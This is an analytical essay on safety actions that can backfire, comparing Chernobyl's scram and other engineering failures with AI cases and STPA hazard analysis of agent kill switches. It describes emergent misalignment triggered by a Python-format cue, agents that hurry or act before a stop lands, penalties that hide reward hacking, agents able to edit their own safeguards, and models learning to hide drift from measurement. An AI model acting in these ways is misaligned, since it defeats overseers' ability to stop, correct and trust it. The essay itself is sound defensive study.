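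The paper's abstract describes all four studies as preregistered, meaning that the researcher recorded the hypotheses and analyses in advance. But the methods section says that the first study, which found the reversal, was exploratory. A pilot had suggested four hypotheses, and the main experiment confirmed none of them and found the reversal unexpectedly. The reversal may be real, but it needs replication, and it did not appear in the other two models.

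The index is also a doubtful measure of harm, because an agent that names a sexual act to refuse it can add to the count of sexual content. More direct evidence suggests that the instruction helped. Late in the Japanese scenario, when the authority figure tried to enforce silence, agents refused 52% of the time without the instruction and 74% with it. Fukui replies that these refusals were too general to help anyone. About 89% of protective speech in Japanese appealed to group harmony, compared with 41% in English, where agents more often defended a particular person. The distinction is sensible, but the share in Japanese was the same with and without the instruction, so the instruction did not cause the reliance on group harmony.

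Fukui reports standardising the first study's scores separately within each combination of language and instruction level, which would make the average index zero in every group. The reported averages range from −1.2 to +1.3, so the actual procedure must have been different.

The second study, with 1,174 runs in 16 languages, suggests that the instruction did less good in some languages than in others, which is a weaker finding than a general reversal. In the first stage of the study, the instruction raised the index in eight languages and lowered it in the other eight. Fukui sorted the languages into two groups by the direction of this change, so the groups were certain to separate completely at that stage. Across all the levels of instruction, the index fell significantly in the group where it had first fallen, but the small rise in the other group was not significant. The difference between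 the groups came entirely from the brackets and asterisks, since sexual content and protective speech did not differ significantly.

The study's other main result is a rise in "dissociation" in 15 of the 16 languages. The dissociation index adds protective speech, which the pathology index subtracts, and it subtracts sexual content. Suppose an instruction raises protective speech by one standard deviation, lowers sexual content by one and leaves private thoughts unchanged. The pathology index then falls by 2, and the dissociation index rises by 2. An instruction that works exactly as intended would therefore look harmful on the dissociation index.

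Fukui also kept the instruction in English for every language tested. Many companies do the same, so the test is realistic, but it cannot distinguish an effect of Japanese from an effect of mixing two languages. Repeating the test with translated instructions would help separate the two. The study gives developers a reason to test safety instructions in every language they support, though it does not establish that such instructions cause harm in Japanese.

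In a third study, of 180 runs, Fukui tried to correct the group-harmony problem by telling agents to address individuals by name. When two of the ten agents received this instruction, they scored 1.7 on the pathology index, while the other eight scored 0.1. Fukui says the correction became the source of the harm. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054), and it relies on the same index.

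### Safety training that mostly worked

Dubiński and colleagues also tested whether ordinary safety training could repair a damaged model. They first trained GPT-4o on insecure code, which makes it give harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. Then they trained it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation.

The repair largely succeeded. After 10,000 examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard test questions, and it scored close to the original model on a test of truthfulness. The researchers then asked the same questions but told the model to format its answers as Python code, which resembled the damaging training data. The rate of misaligned answers rose to 0.41%, about ten times the rate without the cue, while the original model gave none.

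The tenfold difference rests on few answers. The researchers asked eight questions 100 times each in three separately trained models, or about 2,400 times in all, so 0.41% is about ten answers. Most of the misalignment appeared in two of the eight questions. More safety training reduced misalignment both with and without the cue, so its effect did not reverse, but it left a small risk that the standard test was unlikely to detect.

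Mixing the good and bad examples together worked less well. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but with the Python cue, 22.3% of its answers were misaligned. At 90% insecure code, the rate with the cue rose only to 25.0%, and the rate on the standard questions was still below 0.4%. The comparison with the repaired model is rough because the two experiments varied the data in different ways, but it suggests that safety training works better after the bad data than alongside it.

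A developer therefore could not tell from the standard questions whether a fifth or nine-tenths of the training data was insecure code. The cue revealed the problem in both cases, but the researchers knew to try it because they had chosen the insecure code themselves.

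## What the cases share, and what a guarantee for AI would have to say

In most of the cases so far, the safety action had worked before, or would have worked in slightly different circumstances. The people who relied on it lacked one fact about the system's condition at the time. The table compares the main cases, including the pump, which is an invented example.

| Safety action | Hidden condition that set its direction | Time available | Prior warning | Remedy, applied or proposed |
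| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RBMK scram | Almost all rods fully withdrawn | About 3 s | Start-up tests in 1983 | No water beneath the rods, and a faster separate system |
| X-15-3 autopilot lowers its gain | Thin air, where low gain kept the thrusters off | About 3 min | A milder form during development | Fixed gains |
| Rohrs controller raises its gain | A lag that the designer left out | 13 min in the worked run | None, because the error kept shrinking | A cap on the gain |
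| Filter corrects a pump connected backwards | Wrong sign in the filter's model | 0.3 s | None | Test the pump first |
| Knight's rollback | Live orders carried the flag that started the old code | Under 45 min | 97 e-mails before trading began | A cut-off outside the servers |
| Interrupting a Sarsa agent | Interruptions on more than 30% of visits | Many training steps | None | Leave the forced action out of the update |
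| Telling Kimi K3 to stop because its budget was nearly gone | An unfinished task | One reply | Earlier shutdown tests | A cut-off that doesn't need the agent's cooperation |
| Google's penalty for shortcuts | The penalty also reached the written reasoning | One training run | OpenAI's results from 2025 | Keep penalties away from the reasoning |
| Forbidding GPT-4.1 to adopt unexpected characters | Earlier training with the opposite instruction | One reply | None | Train the model to ignore the trigger |

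Five of the nine cases came with a warning, so ignorance was only part of the problem. A warning has to reach the person about to act in a form they can use. Knight's main risk monitor showed positions but not their limits, as the SEC noted, so viewers had to know a limit already to see that the firm had exceeded it. At Chernobyl, even a good alarm during the scram would have come too late, because nobody can diagnose a fault in three seconds.

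The cases differ in what turned the action around:

- The state of the system decided the direction of the RBMK's rods, Knight's rollback and the instruction to GPT-4.1.
- Delay decided it for the Rohrs controller.
- A wrong model misled the pump's filter and the designers of the X-15's automatic thrusters.
- The Sarsa agent and Kimi K3 adapted to the action itself, by avoiding interruption or by hurrying.
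- Google's penalty made shortcuts harder to see.

Some cases fit the table badly. The RBMK's rods also belong with the delays, because they would have reduced power eventually. Google's run shows a loss of visibility, but nobody has established that the penalty increased hacking. Experts disagree about whether the X-15's final oscillation destroyed the aircraft or merely failed to save it. The table omits Nussbaum's controller, because it pushes the wrong way as part of a deliberate search, and the Llama model that seemed to get worse in Japanese, because the index behind that result is doubtful.

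### Looking for the wrong context

Engineers in aviation and the car industry use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for such conditions in advance. They list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls what, and examine each control action. Finally, they work out how each unsafe action could come about.

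Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) lists four ways a control action can be unsafe. A controller may fail to provide the action, provide it when it causes harm, provide it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or apply it for too long or too short a time. The handbook's example is an aircraft's automatic brakes, which are necessary after landing but dangerous during take-off. Engineers would never build in an action that was always unsafe, so each unsafe action listed in an analysis has to include the context that makes it unsafe.

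For the RBMK, analysts using STPA would have asked when inserting all the rods causes harm. The answer would have been "when almost all of them are fully withdrawn", but finding it required knowledge of the rods' geometry and the physics, which STPA does not supply. Several organisations had that knowledge by 1983.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to a coding agent inside a generic frontier AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. Engineers and a safety team can both kill the agent. The researchers classed it as unsafe for the safety team to withhold the kill command when outputs are dangerous, to send it too late, or to send it while the agent is operating normally. With the help of a language model, they generated about 250 detailed scenarios and condensed them into 35 types.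 In several of these types, stopping the agent does damage. The table lists four, with remedies added from ordinary software practice.

| What the agent is doing when the stop arrives | How the stop could cause harm | Possible remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It has deleted old data but not yet written the new | The data stay incomplete | Write and check the new copy before deleting the old one |
| It has exclusive access to a shared resource | Other programs stay locked out | Make such locks expire |
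| It has started other processes | They continue without it | Stop the whole environment |
| It can detect the coming stop | It acts quickly before the stop takes effect | Cut its access first, without notice |

Carlucci and colleagues linked the first two scenarios only to stops that were unnecessary or came too early, but a justified stop can do the same damage. Suppose the agent has deleted a database and is halfway through writing its replacement when the safety team sees it sending data to an outside server. The team is right to stop the agent, but doing so leaves the database deleted and its replacement incomplete. Carlucci and colleagues also listed the agent's evasive action under failures to send the stop command, although the agent evades because someone sent it. An analyst looking for reversals should therefore list the states in which a correct decision to stop does harm, as well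 as possible human mistakes.

The remedy in the first row is a small structural guarantee. If the agent always completes the new copy before deleting the old one, stopping it at any moment leaves at least one complete copy, so nobody has to predict what it will be doing when it is stopped.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that frontier developers' safety frameworks describe workshops and expert discussions but no systematic way of finding hazards. The effort required is a weak reason to go without one. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in an online service. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. However, the trial concerned reliability, and the engineers judged its value in hindsight.

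The results also depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data, so they did not rank their scenarios by likelihood, and they warn that the language model may have skewed which ones they considered. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI-assisted hazard-analysis tool and finds ways the tool could mislead. For example, it could e-mail a report with unresolved errors or follow a system description that someone had tampered with. A hazard analysis is also a safety action, and if it misses a hazard, it can increase risk by making people more confident.

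### What an AI developer could guarantee now

The most direct protection is to change the system so that a fault stays small when nobody intervenes, as engineers did by weakening the RBMK's steam feedback. For a coding agent, this means limiting how much can go wrong before anyone reviews its work. Carlucci and colleagues report that, where companies specify the delay between the end of an agent's session and human review, it is about 30 minutes. An agent that makes ten changes a minute would make 300 more in that time if it kept working. If the agent has to wait once ten changes are unreviewed, the backlog can never exceed ten, however the model behaves. Developers can adopt such a limit now and check it from ordinary logs. The limit does not help if a single change is enough to cause a disaster.

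Developers can also guarantee an action's direction through a system's design. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to an agent that rearranges a user's calendar and e-mails the people affected. One danger is that the agent tells colleagues about a private medical appointment. The researchers wrote a rule that no e-mail may contain information private to people other than its recipient, to be enforced by a program outside the agent. They had software search every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length, and it quickly found leaks without the rule but none with it.

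Blocking an e-mail cannot leak its contents, whatever the agent intended, so this action cannot cause the harm it is meant to prevent. The guarantee depends on private information being labelled correctly, and Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the program to enforce it. It also covers only leaks. Another of their rules requires the agent to notify everyone when a meeting moves. One strict policy they consider forbids e-mail once the agent has listed the calendar's events, which it must do to find a conflict. Under that policy, nobody would hear about the change.

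Blocking is this dependable only if it covers every route to the harm. Suppose a command damages a database 2% of the time, and a developer blocks the command. If the agent then gives up on half its tasks but finds a workaround with a 10% chance of damage for the other half, the risk rises to 5%. Carlucci and colleagues include such workarounds among their scenarios.

When the direction of a safety action's effect depends on conditions, a developer can enforce an operating range, meaning the tasks, tools and model versions for which tests have shown that the action works. Carlucci and colleagues would have the company halt an agent that leaves its validated range, or supervise it more closely. The RBMK's 15-rod limit shows how this rule can be dangerous, since a late shutdown could raise power. An automatic stop should therefore act while the agent is still well inside the range where stopping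 is safe. Developers also need to retest the range after every model upgrade, because monitors tuned to the old model may not suit the new one.

A range is of little use if people or agents can easily override it. At Chernobyl, staff could disable automatic shutdown signals with jumper wires, and the IAEA notes that the procedures sometimes allowed this. In Carlucci and colleagues' scenario, the agents can read their own safeguards' code and have the technical means to try to change it. The limits therefore have to be kept where the agent has no write access.

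An independent second action protects against a flaw in the first, as in the CANDU reactor. If the ordinary stop fails on an AI agent, staff could revoke the agent's credentials or isolate its network. But independence is easy to lose. Carlucci and colleagues found that one function, setting policies and permissions, shaped the work of the developers, the agent, the reviewers and the monitors. Pressure to work faster could loosen all four safeguards together. Regular drills would give better evidence of independence than a diagram. Staff could disable the first stop and measure how long the second takes to remove all access, including through credentials the agent stored earlier.

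Somebody also needs the authority to act. Carlucci and colleagues report that public documents name who may approve early internal deployment of a model but not who may pause or restrict it afterwards. Their table weakens this finding a little, because it shows that the executive who approves deployment may also restrict it as part of general scaling decisions.

The remaining option is to test whether the action reduces or increases harm before relying on it. Developers can copy an agent and its surroundings, run one copy with the safety action and one without, and compare the harm. By the usual statistical standards, telling a 1% rate of harm from a 2% rate takes roughly 2,300 runs of each kind. The average result can still hide a state in which the action increases harm. If an action cuts the risk from 2% to 1% in most states but raises it to 10% in one state out of twenty, the average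 still falls to 1.45%. STPA can help developers choose which states to test separately.

Limits on access and speed are the best candidates for immediate use, because the evidence for them concerns ordinary software that engineers can inspect. Training penalties and written instructions are much weaker candidates, because although developers can test them, nobody yet knows the range of conditions in which they have the intended effect rather than the opposite one.

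### Could safety itself be the reversal?

A more radical argument applies to AI safety as a whole. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk. The chalk would help her climb higher, so she would fall further. The philosophers argue that safety measures may do the same for AI, on four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur. They suggest counting only events directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
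2. The more powerful we expect AI to be at its first failure, the worse we should expect things to go.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at that first failure.
4. We should not do what we expect to make things worse.

A simple model shows how much depends on the first premise. It assumes that a failure today would cause 1 unit of harm, that this harm is multiplied by 1.65 each year as AI becomes more powerful, and that failures occur at random at a constant average rate. The table gives the expected harm from the first failure for different lengths of the dangerous period.

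| Average failures per year | Danger lasts 1 year | Danger lasts 5 years | Danger never ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.04 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 1.84 | 2.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.57 | 2.36 | 6.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.94 | Unlimited |

The argument holds if the danger never ends, because failure is then certain and every improvement in safety makes the first failure worse. If the danger lasts a year, every improvement reduces the expected harm. In the five-year column, moderate improvements increase the expected harm and only a very large one reduces it.

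The model also counts only the first failure. If failures recur and AI keeps growing more powerful regardless of them, total expected harm is proportional to the failure rate, so halving the rate halves the harm. Responding to a similar objection, Cappelen and colleagues say their reasoning applies to each climb in turn. But comparing one climb with another leaves out that a safer climber falls less often.

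They have a stronger reply to people who think safety will improve faster than danger grows. Every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment, and near-perfection becomes ever harder to achieve. But failure is not certain just because the risk never reaches zero. If the failure rate starts at 0.1 per year and halves every year, the chance of ever having a failure is only about 13%. Their argument holds only if the rate stops falling at some level above zero, which is plausible for human error but not proved.

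The argument also applies only to some measures. Cappelen and colleagues exempt sterilising surgical instruments and ordinary efforts to limit damage, because these don't make the danger grow. Limits on an agent's access restrict its power, so the third premise fails for them unless people respond to their success by building something stronger. That could happen, and the philosophers suggest that AI that seems safe will attract more funding. Before adopting a measure, a developer could ask what extra power people will grant the AI because of it.

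### Alignment as feedback control

Alignment, the effort to give AI the goals its developers intend, can be treated as a feedback problem. On this view, developers don't have to give a continually learning model perfect values at the start. They measure its behaviour after each round of learning, correct any drift, and pause the model whenever they need more time. This is attractive because feedback handles unforeseen errors well, and a pause removes the delay that destabilised the Rohrs controller.

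But it needs a correction whose direction is known and a measurement that stays accurate. Suppose a model's deviation from its intended behaviour starts at 1 and would grow by 20% a round if uncorrected. Each correction removes 60% of the deviation that the developers can measure. They can measure all of it at first, but training also teaches the model to hide it, so the measurable share falls by 30% a round.

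| Round | True deviation | Measured deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 12 | 1.22 | 0.02 |

The developers see steady progress, although the true deviation has been growing since the fourth round. The corrections have not reversed, since without them the deviation would have reached 8.9. But the developers may now give the model more freedom because of a false reading. Measurements not used in training, such as hidden tests, would make this less likely.

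### States that nobody can list

Tests cannot cover every state of a learned system. Thirty yes-or-no conditions give more than a billion combinations, and a large model has vastly more internal states. A guarantee about the agent's access can cover every state without listing them. For example, an agent that has no valid credentials for a database cannot use them to log in, whatever its internal state.

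The objection still holds where harm can pass through a permitted channel. A coding agent must be able to submit code, and a reviewer may miss a well-hidden flaw. Carlucci and colleagues point out that reviewers often read the agent's explanation before or alongside its code, which can lead even a careful reviewer to confirm the agent's account. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) leaves open whether its STPA-based framework can be applied to AI that matches or surpasses people in general ability. The framework does not yet fully cover systems that improve themselves.

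### Where the reactor stops being a guide

Reactivity is a single quantity, and physicists know what changes it. Soviet computer models gave widely different estimates of the size of the Chernobyl surge, but they all gave the same direction. AI has no comparable quantity. "Risk" may mean leaked data, a damaged database or an agent that evades its monitors, and no established theory predicts how a training penalty will change each of them.

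Unlike a reactor, an AI agent may also anticipate its operators. The RBMK's rods would have had the same effect whether or not anyone had planned to press the button, but an AI agent may read about its own shutdown procedure or behave differently when it recognises a test, so its measured response to one stop may not predict its response to the next.

AI developers have one advantage over reactor engineers. If they have saved an agent's state and surroundings, they can repeat the same moment thousands of times, with and without the stop. Nobody could restore Chernobyl 4 to its condition at 01:23:40 and try the shutdown again with the rods half a metre lower.
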